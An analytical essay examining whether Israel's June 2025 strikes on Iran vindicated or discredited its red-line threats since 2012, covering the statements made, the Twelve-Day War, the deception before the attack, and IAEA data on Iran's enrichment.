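# Whether the 2025 strikes on Iran vindicated or discredited thirteen years of Israeli threats

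## What Israel threatened from 2012 and what it did in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders. The fighting, usually called the Twelve-Day War, ended on 24 June, two days after the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. Israeli leaders had said for decades that they would never let Iran have a nuclear weapon. In 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu went further and drew a red line on a diagram at a particular stage of Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2021 his successor told the United Nations that Iran had crossed every such line, but Israel had still not openly attacked the nuclear program.

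This record is commonly read in three ways. Israel may have meant the threats all along and carried them out once it could. The threats may never have bound Israel's conduct, in which case the 2025 attack had other causes. Or Israel may have made them mainly to get the United States to tighten sanctions or do the bombing itself. The record also includes a second war, the 2026 Iran war, which began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. The dispute is also relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a newer idea under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

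### Enrichment and the vocabulary of threats

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and Iran does this by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use roughly 90 percent. Most of the separation work comes early, so uranium at 60 percent, which Iran was making by 2021, is a short technical step from weapons grade.

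Turning enriched uranium into a usable bomb, known as weaponization, also requires a detonator and a warhead, and engineers can do much of this work in small buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, can measure a declared uranium stockpile far more easily than it can find a hidden workshop.

A red line is a point at which a government has publicly said it will act, usually by force. Enforcement means carrying out the threat after the other side crosses the line. Credibility is how likely the threatened side thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. Israel could therefore fully intend to strike and still lack credibility if Iran's leaders doubted that it would.

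Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from doing what they have not yet done ("do not enrich to 90 percent"). Compellence means using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing ("dismantle the centrifuges"), and it is generally harder because the target has to back down in public. A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that the attacker expects later, while a preemptive strike meets an attack that is about to come. Governments prefer the word "preemptive" because the legal case for preemption is stronger.

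### What Israeli leaders said, 2011 to 2024

Some Israeli statements about Iran's program set deadlines, some set thresholds for the program itself, and the rest were general vows with no date or measurable threshold.

The best-known deadline came from Ehud Barak, then defense minister, in an interview on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2011) that aired on 20 November. He described Iran as entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its program over more and more sites, and said it would take "probably three quarters, before no one can do anything practically about it". The Jerusalem Post's *Barak Intl community starts to accept zone of immunity* instead defined the zone by depth, with Iran reaching it once everything it needs for a weapon is too far underground for Israeli weapons to be effective. Under either definition, Barak was estimating when a military option would be lost. Three quarters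 of a year from the interview was August 2012.

Barak told Zakaria that he did not mean the day Iran would have a nuclear device, and when Zakaria asked whether Israel was going to attack, he answered that this was not a subject for public discussion. Two days later Makovsky (2011), an analyst at the Washington Institute, wrote in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran* that the interview was the first time an Israeli official had made clear that technical capacity might limit the ability to strike. He inferred that without tougher sanctions Israel would grow more likely to attack while it still could. That is a fair inference, but Barak did not say it himself.

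Makovsky also gave a reason to discount the talk. Before Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, its officials had stopped raising the subject with Washington, and the Americans assumed Israel had lost interest. If the same pattern held, a strike on Iran would be more likely once Barak stopped giving interviews.

By the summer of 2012, the belief that Netanyahu was threatening war was driving the crisis. Investigative journalist Gareth Porter reviewed the public record and observed on 19 July, in *Netanyahu Refuses Explicit Iran Attack Threat* (Porter, 2012), that neither Netanyahu nor Barak had ever explicitly threatened in public to attack Iran. Both had recently refused to do so when interviewers invited them to. When asked what Israel would do, Netanyahu's stock reply was "I never talk about that". He came closest to a threat in March 2012, when he warned that Iran must halt its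 program "or suffer the consequences", without saying who would impose them. That spring, officials told a few Israeli reporters off the record that Israel would soon strike unless the world stopped Iran by summer. The reporters were not allowed to quote the briefings or identify the officials.

For contrast, Porter cited Shaul Mofaz, deputy prime minister in the previous government, who said in June 2008: "If Iran continues with its program for developing nuclear weapons, we will attack it." This is compellence in its plainest form, with a demand, a consequence and a named attacker. But Porter also cited a retired US Air Force officer who had met Israeli air force officials in 2006 and concluded that they lacked the aerial refueling for an effective attack. The most explicit threat in the record therefore dates from a time when Israel probably could not have carried it out, so explicitness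 is a bad guide to readiness. Porter wrote that the absence of such a threat from Netanyahu did not rule out an attack, and he did not conclude that Netanyahu was bluffing. He suggested that Netanyahu and Barak, reportedly a minority in their security cabinet, could not commit the government to an attack.

In *The Red Line*, his speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb and divided Iran's path into three stages: producing enough low-enriched, then medium-enriched, then high-enriched uranium for a first bomb. He said Iran had completed the first stage and was 70 percent of the way there. He predicted that it would finish the second by the following spring or summer and would then need only months, possibly weeks, to have the material for a bomb. He drew his red line before the end of the second stage.

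He also explained why he put the line at enrichment, comparing a bomb to gunpowder and a fuse. Enriching the uranium, the gunpowder, takes years and requires large industrial plants that other countries can see and hit, he argued. But Iran could build the detonator, the fuse, within months in a workshop the size of a classroom, and no intelligence agency could promise to find that workshop in time. A government that waited for proof of weaponization might therefore wait too long. The argument is serious, but he did not dwell on the fact that enrichment falls well short of a weapon, so Iran could cross his line while denying, perhaps truthfully, that it had decided to build one.

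News reports differed on where the line was. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* put it at 90 percent of the path to a bomb, which fits the three stages. DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* mistook the percentages for enrichment levels and said Iran would reach 70 percent enrichment by the next summer. The mistake changes the later verdict. If the line was at 90 percent enrichment, Iran had not crossed it with its 60 percent uranium in 2021. If the line came before the end of the medium stage, as Netanyahu said, 60 percent was well past it, because the medium-grade uranium Iran was producing in 2012 was enriched to only about 20 percent. A figure in kilograms would have left less room for confusion, but Netanyahu didn't give one.

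Netanyahu also did not say that Israel would attack. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he told the Assembly, and he predicted that Iran would back down when faced with a clear one. He was making a claim about deterrence and left the punishment unstated, although he did call enrichment plants the only nuclear installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target". The United Nations' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* (2012) summarized the speech as a call on the international community to set the line. The Forward wrote that he "appeared to pull back" from threatening an imminent Israeli attack. Porter's observation from July therefore still held after this speech, the most famous threat of the period.

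The later statements are mostly vows. On 14 July 2015 six powers and Iran concluded an agreement that lifted sanctions in return for limits on the nuclear program. The Embassy of Israel's *Security Cabinet rejects nuclear deal with Iran* (2015) gives Netanyahu's response. He said the cabinet had determined that the agreement did not bind Israel. His government had never committed itself to preventing an agreement, he said, but it had committed itself to preventing an Iranian bomb, "and this commitment stands". He also said that Iran "has yet to cross" the line he drew in 2012, though he now described that line slightly differently. In 2012 he had placed it before Iran finished the medium stage of enrichment, and in 2015 he called it a line "for the high enrichment of uranium". The two lines are close, but a country could amass a bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium and cross only the 2012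 one.

Three years later, Netanyahu told the General Assembly that Israel would never let a regime that called for its destruction develop nuclear weapons: "Not now, not in ten years, not ever" (Netanyahu, 2018, *PM Netanyahu spricht vor der UN-Generalversammlung*, in English). He promised action against Iran in Syria, Lebanon and Iraq, and otherwise "whenever and wherever" Israel had to act, but he did not name Iran's own territory.

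In *PM Bennet at the UN GA*, his successor, Naftali Bennett (2021), told the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2021 that "All red lines have been crossed" and complained that Iran was getting away with it, then vowed that "We will not allow Iran to acquire a nuclear weapon." Another published version of the speech, *Prime Minister Naftali Bennett's Address to the United Nations General Assembly* (Bennett, 2021), includes enrichment to 60 percent among the things he said Iran was getting away with. He announced no action to enforce the lines he said had been crossed, and fell back on a vow that had not yet been broken. The Associated Press, in PBS's *Israeli prime minister denounces Iran, ignores Palestinians in U.N. speech*, nevertheless interpreted the speech as a threat to act alone if the world did not.

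By September 2024 Netanyahu was prime minister again and Israel was at war in Gaza. That month, in *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly*, Netanyahu (2024) said Israel's actions had delayed Iran's nuclear program "by perhaps a decade" without stopping it, and promised that Israel would do "everything in its power" to prevent a weapon. He also told Tehran, "If you strike us, we will strike you." Iran fired missiles at Israel within days, and Israel bombed Iran before the end of October. Netanyahu could evidently make a short, explicit threat in Israel's own name and enforce it within weeks, but he had not phrased the nuclear threat that way.

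### The Twelve-Day War

Israel struck in the early hours of 13 June 2025. By 06:30 more than 200 fighter jets had flown five waves of attacks and dropped over 330 munitions on about 100 targets. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sabotaged air defenses from inside Iran with weapons smuggled in beforehand. The opening attacks killed some 30 generals and nine nuclear scientists and hit Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The Israeli military's retrospective, *1 Year Since Operation Rising Lion* (2026), lists the targets of the whole campaign as nuclear infrastructure, missile factories, headquarters, air defenses and senior commanders. That list is much wider than the red line of 2012, which concerned only enrichment.

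In *Operation Rising Lion*, his address announcing the attack, Netanyahu (2025) said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to weaponize it. He said the hardest decision a leader faces is "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized", which is almost the definition of a preventive strike. The Israeli military called the attack "preemptive", according to JNS's *Israel strikes ‘at heart’ of Iran’s nuclear program, Netanyahu says* (2025), and the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, wrote to the UN Security Council of an "imminent threat". By the definitions above, Netanyahu's description is more accurate, at least for the nuclear part of the campaign, because even he put a completed weapon between a few months and a year away.

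Iran retaliated the same evening, and over the war it launched more than 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 attack drones at Israel. Most failed to get through, but some struck apartment blocks, a hospital, a research institute and the oil refinery at Haifa. On 15 June one strike in Bat Yam, south of Tel Aviv, killed nine people. Israel in turn widened its attacks to airbases, missile launchers, fuel depots, the state broadcaster and the intelligence chiefs of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader.

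On 22 June the United States, which until then had only helped to shoot down Iranian missiles, struck Iran's three main nuclear sites in an operation named Midnight Hammer. B-2 bombers hit Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground near Qom, while a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar.

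President Trump announced a ceasefire on 23 June. Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* reports that at 3 a.m. on 24 June, hours before the ceasefire was due to begin, Israeli aircraft carried out their heaviest attacks of the war, on security forces in Tehran. After the ceasefire began, Israel accused Iran of firing three more missiles, which Iran's military denied, and prepared a large retaliation. Trump told Netanyahu to stop. Israel hit one radar installation near Tehran, and Netanyahu's office said it "refrained from additional attacks".

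Iran's government counted 1,060 dead and 5,800 wounded. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, counted 1,190 dead: 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it could not identify as either. The usual official figures for Israel are 32 civilians and one off-duty soldier killed and 3,238 people wounded. JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, gives 28 civilians and one off-duty soldier killed and over 3,300 people wounded. By any of these counts, more than thirty people died in Iran for each person who died in Israel.

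Assessments of the damage to Iran's nuclear program differ in tone. Netanyahu (2025), in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, said on 24 June that Israel had sent the program "to oblivion", and credited the American military with destroying Fordow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026), a favorable reconstruction of the campaign from open sources, says only that it "significantly set back" the program.

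### Which statement was the threat

Israeli officials used all three kinds of statement to justify the attack. In his address of 13 June, Netanyahu repeated the vow that Israel would never allow those who called for its annihilation to develop the means, and added, "Tonight, Israel backs those words with action." He did not mention the line he had drawn in 2012. In their letter to the Security Council, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa’ar (2025) called the operation the "last window of opportunity", the same argument Barak had made in 2011. A government website launched during the war, excerpted in Daily Alert's *New State of Israel Website* (2025), presented "the enforcement of red lines" as essential to international security. Whether Israel kept its word therefore depends on which kind of statement is being judged.

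Netanyahu said in July 2015 that Iran had not crossed his red line, and Bennett said in September 2021 that Iran had crossed every line. Counting from Bennett's speech, Israel attacked nearly four years late. A defender of Israel's record can point out that Netanyahu never named Israel as the enforcer or said how quickly enforcement would follow. Both points are true and help excuse the delay, but they also imply that the red line was a weak deterrent, because a line without a stated enforcer or penalty gives Iran little reason to stop at it.

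Barak's deadline is different because it was a forecast, not a promise of action, and it proved wrong. He had said that in about nine months "no one" would be able to do anything practical about the program, but more than thirteen years later Israeli and American aircraft did extensive damage to it. He may have been right that Israel could not act alone against the deepest site, Fordow, since Netanyahu credited the Americans with that strike. Still, anyone in Tehran who took the deadline as a warning of war in 2012 saw it pass without one, and could reasonably have discounted the next warning.

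Of Israel's threats, the vow to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon best matches the record, but it is also the weakest test. Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025, so Israel had not broken the vow in any of the thirteen years in which it held back. The US director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Sanctions, sabotage or Iran's own caution could have kept Iran from getting a weapon just as well as bombing. The attack was consistent with the vow, but the vow did not require it on that date, or perhaps at all.

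Netanyahu described his promise as one made to the citizens of Israel, telling them on 24 June, "For decades, I have promised you that Iran would not have nuclear weapons." Ynet News, in *Netanyahu*, quoted a narrower promise from two days earlier, after the American strikes. He said he had promised "from the beginning of the operation", nine days before, that Iran's nuclear facilities would be destroyed, and that he had now kept that promise. The victory statement of 24 June also contained a new threat. If anyone in Iran tried to rebuild the nuclear project, Israel would act "with the same determination and the same force" to stop it. This threat had a trigger, an act and a named attacker, everything that Porter had looked for in 2012 and not found. Eight months later Israel and the United States attacked Iran again.

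## The case that the strikes vindicated the threats

Many people had stopped expecting an attack long before June 2025. In October 2014 a senior official in the Obama administration told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that Netanyahu was a "coward" about Iran's nuclear program and that it was too late for him to strike. In 2018 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, called Netanyahu "the boy who can't stop crying wolf" and mocked his bomb cartoon, as Israel Hayom (2018) reported.

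Some commentators quickly cited the attack as an answer to those who had doubted Netanyahu. Berman (2025), in *Many Doubted Netanyahu Would Follow Through*, wrote on the first day that he had "finally pulled the trigger". The full article, republished by the Washington think tank JINSA, recalls speculation that Netanyahu was using the Iran issue to stay "in power and out of jail", and predicts that few will now doubt his resolve. The Jerusalem Post wrote that "Netanyahu's threats weren't hollow; they were shelved." After American bombers joined the attack, another analysis in the same newspaper called the outcome "a rare moment of vindication".

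The American official was wrong about what Netanyahu would do. The strikes don't refute Zarif's taunt as easily, because the boy who cried wolf gave false warnings, not empty threats. Zarif was denying that Iran was building a bomb, and an Israeli attack can't show whether it was.

### A promise without a date

The case for vindication starts from Israel's vow that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. The vow set no date for an attack, so Israel had not broken it by waiting. In his address of 13 June, Netanyahu argued that Iran was using negotiations to buy time and that Israel had no choice but to act at once. Two days later, in Fox News' *Netanyahu says there will not be a 'second Holocaust'*, he described a "dual existential threat": a rush to turn enriched uranium into bombs, and a missile industry heading for 3,600 missiles a year. He was still saying in June 2026, in *PM Netanyahu's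 Statement on Iran and Hezbollah Violating the Ceasefire*, that the strike had thwarted an immediate threat.

The missiles are harder to fit into this argument. Netanyahu tied them to the vow by warning that they could soon carry nuclear warheads, but he also called them an intolerable threat even with conventional ones. The conventional threat may be a good reason for war, but destroying missile factories does not by itself keep a promise about nuclear weapons.

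Those who say the strikes vindicated the threats also have to explain why Israel waited so long to carry them out. Eyal Tsir Cohen, a former senior intelligence official in the Israeli prime minister's office, and Jesse Weinberg, his colleague at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, offer an explanation in RealClearWire's *What Can We Learn from Israel's Attack on Iran*. They write that Israel spent years trying to avoid war by threatening it credibly. It ran war games, showed off its exercises and announced red lines, and it worked with Washington to get Iran to accept a negotiated agreement. In their account, the delay gave sanctions and talks a chance to work, but Tehran mistook the restraint for weakness, and Israel went to war only after the alternatives had failed.

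This is a coherent defense of Israel's sincerity, but Tsir Cohen and Weinberg are describing compellence, and by their own account it failed. They conclude that in the Middle East "only the use of force validates the threat of force", which implies that the warnings before June 2025 lacked credibility, however sincerely Israel meant them. They attribute Iran's disbelief to a regional "strategic mindset" but offer no evidence for one. The simpler explanation is that Iran had heard such warnings for more than a decade without suffering an open attack on its nuclear program.

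The Jerusalem Post's account of the delay is less consistent. It calls the thirteen years "a long, calculated wait for the right moment", yet it also reports that Israeli generals, intelligence chiefs and ministers, along with American objections, blocked Netanyahu between 2010 and 2012. His plans can fairly be called "shelved", but the wait was not "calculated" in at least those years, because he did not choose it.

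The calculation is easier to see after October 2023. The Post reported that Yaakov Amidror, a former head of Israel's National Security Council, told a webinar that Israel made its key decision three days after Hamas attacked it from Gaza. It would take on Iran's allies one at a time, first Hamas and then Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to deter an attack on itself. The fall of Syria's government in December 2024 left Israeli aircraft a clear route to western Iran. Israel also bombed Iran twice in 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *After Years of Waiting, Israel's Netanyahu Finally Makes His Move on Iran*, a Reuters feature, cites Israeli military sources as saying the strikes disabled four Russian-made air defense systems, one of them near Natanz. In November 2024 the defense minister, Israel Katz, declared Iran "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear sites.

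It is unclear how much of this came from preparing to keep a promise and how much from luck. Amidror himself said that the leader of Hamas started the war without consulting Iran or Hezbollah, and the Post describes the collapse of the Syrian government as unexpected. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, summarizing a report by Axios, says the clandestine preparations for the strike took eight months. They therefore began in October 2024, long after Netanyahu's 2012 speech, although Israel had been recruiting agents and gathering intelligence in Iran for much longer. Reuven Hazan, a political scientist at Hebrew University, told Michigan Public that Netanyahu had talked about an attack for decades but that it had become possible only in the previous several months.

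Israel also lacked some of the force it needed. According to the Post's later analysis, Israeli officials understood that their air force alone would struggle to set the program back by more than a year. Netanyahu and his minister Ron Dermer had been sharing intelligence with Trump to win him over. In May, when the opposition leader accused Netanyahu in parliament of wrecking relations with Washington, he answered with a hand gesture that means "be patient". The Post presents this as a patient strategy that succeeded, but it also judges that Trump would probably have stayed out if the first Israeli strikes had gone badly. Israel had built a force that could start the campaign, but it took the risk that the United States would not help finish it.

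### Iraq, Syria and the Begin doctrine

Israel had bombed nuclear reactors twice before, at Osiraq in Iraq in 1981 and at Al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. Days after the 1981 raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it, a policy since known as the Begin doctrine. In Ynet's *The next-generation version of the 'Begin Doctrine'*, Avi Kalo counts the June 2025 strikes as the doctrine's third use. He argues that Israel struck each time just before its enemy could take an irreversible step, which for Iraq and Syria was switching on a reactor and for Iran was mounting a warhead on a missile.

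Three prime ministers ordered such attacks over 44 years, which is the best evidence that the vow was more than Netanyahu's personal rhetoric. Foreign leaders could easily infer that Israel would attack again. The Jerusalem Post reports that around the turn of the century, Vladimir Putin supposedly assured José María Aznar, then prime minister of Spain, that Russia could safely sell Iran air defenses because Israel would "take care of" any bomb. The story rests on Aznar's recollection in a 2012 lecture, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

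But neither of the earlier reactor raids followed a public red line like the one Netanyahu drew for Iran. Begin announced his doctrine after the raid, and before it, as Makovsky recounted in 2011, Israeli officials had stopped raising the reactor with Washington. The two raids show that Israel is willing to bomb a hostile state's reactor, but not that it carries out attacks it has spent years announcing. An Iranian analyst who studied them might have concluded that Iran should fear Israeli silence more than Israeli threats.

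Iran's program also differed from the ones Israel had attacked in Iraq and Syria. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, points out that Iran had fortified and dispersed its sites, put many of them deep underground, and had far more expertise than either country had when Israel attacked it. He objects to the claim that Netanyahu passed "the Begin test with distinction". Early intelligence reports put the setback at between several months and a few years, and no one could account for the uranium enriched to 60 percent. If the Begin doctrine requires Israel to destroy the program rather than just attack it, Berenji is right that the celebrations were premature.

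Kalo's idea of a threshold raises a further difficulty. In 2012 Netanyahu drew his red line at enrichment because he thought weaponization was too easy to hide. In 2025 he said he ordered the strikes after learning that a secret Iranian group was working on weaponization. If he was right in 2012, Israel then spent years running a risk he had called unacceptable. His defenders can reply that Israeli intelligence had become good enough to find hidden weapons work, which is plausible given how deeply Israeli agents had penetrated Iran by 2025. That would still mean the 2012 red line was in the wrong place, or at least that Israel had come to treat it that way.

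### Trump's 60 days

One deadline in this history expired just before an attack, but Trump set it, not Netanyahu. In March 2025 he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and allowing two months for a new nuclear agreement. Axios' *Trump's letter to Iran included 2-month deadline for new nuclear deal* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the two months ran from the letter's delivery or from the start of negotiations. Counted from delivery, they would have ended in mid-May. Doran's *The Ultimate Deception* counts from about 12 April to 11 June. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, puts the expiry on Thursday 12 June. Israel attacked early on Friday 13 June. After the bombing had begun, Trump wrote "Today is day 61" in *Truth Social Posts of June 13, 2025*.

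Some commentators thought this settled the matter. *How the West got the Israel-Iran war so wrong*, in the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle, contrasted the attack with ignored "Syria-style" red lines, an allusion to President Obama, who warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons and did not bomb it when it used them the next year. Trump, in its account, "negotiated first, then acted as he said he would". Doran, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, agrees, and recalls that in May Trump had offered to blow up Iran's nuclear facilities either "nicely", under supervision, or "viciously".

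It is less clear who enforced whose threat. On the night of the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States was not involved. Hours earlier, Trump had said that the United States and Iran were "fairly close to a pretty good agreement". Tsir Cohen and Weinberg insist that Israel alone decided to attack. If so, Israel was not carrying out an American ultimatum, though it may have found the deadline convenient. If Israel was acting for Trump, the attack vindicates a warning that was about two months old. Either way, the attack does little to vindicate the Israeli warnings of 2012 to 2024, which had no such deadline.

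### Deception and disbelief

American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks in Oman on Sunday 15 June. Israel struck two days earlier. Riboua, in *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, describes how Israel kept Iran off guard. The security cabinet approved the attack at a meeting disguised as a routine discussion of the hostages in Gaza, and the ministers signed secrecy agreements. Netanyahu's office said he would attend his son's wedding. His team also let rumors circulate that he and Trump had fallen out over Iran.

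The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both reported that a sixth round of talks was scheduled, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had publicly confirmed the date. Riboua, who is also at the Hudson Institute, therefore goes too far in calling the round "fictitious". Aaron David Miller, a former State Department negotiator, made a narrower claim, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump must have known the meeting would not take place and "continued to create the fiction" that it would.

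Trump's part in the deception remains uncertain. In The Times of Israel's *Trump 'played the game together with Israel'*, an Israeli official describes full coordination. LBCI's summary of the Axios report cites two Israeli officials who said Trump only pretended to oppose the attack. It adds that Netanyahu's aides told reporters Trump had used a phone call to try to stop a strike, when the call was really about coordinating one. These officials had an obvious interest in making American support look firm during the war. Doran thinks the disagreement was real, and that Iran's leaders saw it accurately but failed to see that Trump meant his threats. He writes that the heart of the deception was "the absence of deception entirely". Middle East Forum's *Trump and Netanyahu Were Speaking the Truth. Get Used to It* makes the same argument. Riboua's account of false cues and Doran's account of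 plain speaking can't both be the main explanation, but both authors treat Iran's disbelief as what gave Israel its opportunity.

Doran also explains why Khamenei might have doubted Trump. That spring Trump said he would hold Iran responsible for attacks by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, but then made a separate deal with them while they were still firing at Israel. On 4 June Khamenei declared that the United States "can't do a damn thing" about Iran's program. According to Riboua, Tehran saw the 60-day limit as "a political signal, not a real deadline" and kept enriching uranium.

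She nevertheless praises Israel for achieving surprise and for having "enforced red lines that others had only articulated", and she warns that failing to enforce them weakens deterrence. But a threat can stop Iran from enriching only if its leaders expect an attack when they continue. Leaders who expect an attack will scatter their commanders and move to shelters, which defeats surprise. Iran's disbelief may explain why the attack succeeded so well, but if so, the attack is not evidence that Iran had believed the warnings. According to The Wall Street Journal, Israeli planners needed surprise even though Israeli officials had "long telegraphed their punch". To achieve it, Israel had to make an attack look less likely during the weeks when Trump's deadline was supposed to be putting pressure on Iran.

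A defender of the threats can resolve the contradiction by arguing that Iran's leaders took the threat of an attack seriously but misjudged its timing. For *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes' extensive toll, officials say*, Fassihi interviewed half a dozen senior Iranian officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guards. They said the leadership had spent more than a week preparing for an Israeli attack if the talks failed, but never expected one before the meeting scheduled for Sunday. It had dismissed reports of an imminent strike as propaganda meant to extract concessions. Senior commanders slept at home, and the head of the Guards' aerospace force met his staff at a base in Tehran despite an order not to gather in one place. Israel killed them when it bombed the base.

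Fassihi spoke to people close to the decisions, so her account is better evidence of what Iran's leaders believed than Doran's or Riboua's, although officials explaining a disaster may prefer to say they misjudged only the date. If she is right, the general threat had some credibility, and Israel needed Iran to be wrong only about the timing. But that would also mean Iran's leaders partly believed the threat and still refused to give up enrichment. The attack vindicated Israel's willingness to use force, but not the usefulness of having threatened it.

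The attack could still make the next warning more believable. A later analysis in the Jerusalem Post predicted this, describing a new deterrence built "not on declarations but on actions". But a threat meant to change someone's behavior also contains a promise that the attack will not come if they comply or while they are negotiating in good faith. The bombing came two days before a scheduled meeting, and Araghchi called it a "betrayal" of diplomacy (Hubenko, Shelton and Jones, 2025, *Iran calls Israeli attack a 'betrayal' of diplomacy*). A week later Trump said he would decide "within two weeks" whether to join the war, and his bombers struck within three days. That raid took place eight months before the 2026 Iran war. While it was under way, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff messaged Araghchi that it was a one-off and that Washington wanted Iran to return to negotiations, according to Axios'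 *It was a headfake* (2025).

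## The case that the strikes discredited the threats

The opposing case rests on the years in which Israel did not attack. By June 2025 Iran had long since passed points that Israeli leaders had called intolerable, and Israel bombed only once an attack had become less risky and Washington had stopped objecting. On this view, the strikes show that Israel was willing to use force in 2025, but its announced red lines had little influence on when it did so.

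### Critics of the threats and critics of the war

Two weeks after Netanyahu's bomb cartoon, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in Foreign Policy that unfulfilled threats "necessarily erode deterrence". His article, *Red Lines in the Sand*, traced a series of Israeli retreats. In 2004 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon drew the line at the "technical capability" to run an enrichment plant. As Iran neared that capability, Shaul Mofaz, then defense minister, moved the line to enrichment itself. Once Iran was enriching, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert moved it again, to enrichment beyond a limited number of cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. Allison wrote that Israel "hit the repeat button" each time Iran crossed a line.

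His list is a little unfair because it mixes threats with descriptions of danger. Calling a step "unacceptable" or a "point of no return" is not the same as saying that Israel will bomb. Still, Israeli leaders used much the same language for both, so Iranian officials had no easy way to tell them apart. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* makes a similar complaint about the United States and its partners as well as Israel, arguing that governments erode their credibility when they keep shifting their red lines.

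Ehud Barak, who had issued some of the best-known warnings, came to a similar view after leaving office. In *What Israel must do to stop Iran's nuclear program*, he endorsed Bennett's complaint about an "unbearable gap" between the Netanyahu government's rhetoric and its actions. He wrote that Netanyahu had picked a fight with Obama and so missed a chance to build up Israel's military strength. Barak was by then a political opponent of Netanyahu, and Ynet's *Bravado is not an effective weapon against Iran* replied that Barak had been Netanyahu's defense minister in 2012.

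The most useful evidence since the strikes comes from Eric Brewer, a former director for counterproliferation at the US National Security Council. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) concludes that no single Iranian nuclear step set off the June attack, and that the Trump administration's consent was probably crucial. But he does not call Israel's threats empty, and he thinks the risk of detection and attack made Iran hesitate to build a bomb.

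Many critics of the war do not dispute that the threats were sincere. New Lines Magazine's *What Did Israel Achieve With Its 12-Day War Against Iran?* (2025) argues that Iran posed no imminent threat and that Netanyahu wanted the world to forget about Gaza. Yuval Diskin, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, objected in April 2012 that an attack would not end the program, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In 2026 Barak told an interviewer that "none of the major goals were achieved", as The Jerusalem Post reported. All of these criticisms could be correct even if Netanyahu had meant his threats since 2012.

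A domestic political motive would better support the case that the strikes discredited the threats, because a prime minister who goes to war to save his coalition is not enforcing a red line. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The 12-Day War* (2025) points out that Israel attacked a day after Netanyahu narrowly survived a vote in parliament. But the operation had been in preparation for eight months, so it can't have been a reaction to that week's vote, though he may have welcomed the timing.

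### Iranian steps that drew no open attack

Allison's list ends in 2012, but IAEA reports give dates and quantities for later developments. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) covers the 20 percent uranium and the early years at Fordow. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) dates each later rise in enrichment, and its September 2025 edition estimates Iran's stockpile on the day Israel attacked. The stockpile figure for February 2023 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023).

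| Iranian step | Dates and quantities | Had an Israeli statement named it as a line? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 20 percent uranium | Production began in February 2010. By November 2013 Iran had made 410.4 kg and still held about 196 kg as gas. | Yes. Netanyahu drew his 2012 line just short of one bomb's worth, and Iran stayed below it in these years. |
| Enrichment at Fordow | Production began in December 2011 and reached 221.4 kg of 20 percent uranium by November 2013. Iran restarted the plant in November 2019 and began enriching to 60 percent there in November 2022. | Loosely. Barak warned about buried sites, but as a forecast, with no stated penalty. |
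| 60 percent enrichment | Began on 17 April 2021. | Not by number. Netanyahu's 2015 phrase "high enrichment" arguably covers it, and Bennett complained of it afterwards. |
| Particles near 84 percent | Inspectors took the samples at Fordow on 22 January 2023. | Only through the same 2015 phrase, which did not mention traces. |
| Stockpile of 60 percent uranium | 87.5 kg in February 2023 and 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. | Indirectly. It far exceeded the one bomb's worth of the 2012 line, but Netanyahu had given no figure in kilograms. |

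The 2013 figures are weights of uranium gas, while the 2023 and 2025 figures are weights of the uranium alone. The gas weighs about 50% more than the uranium in it.

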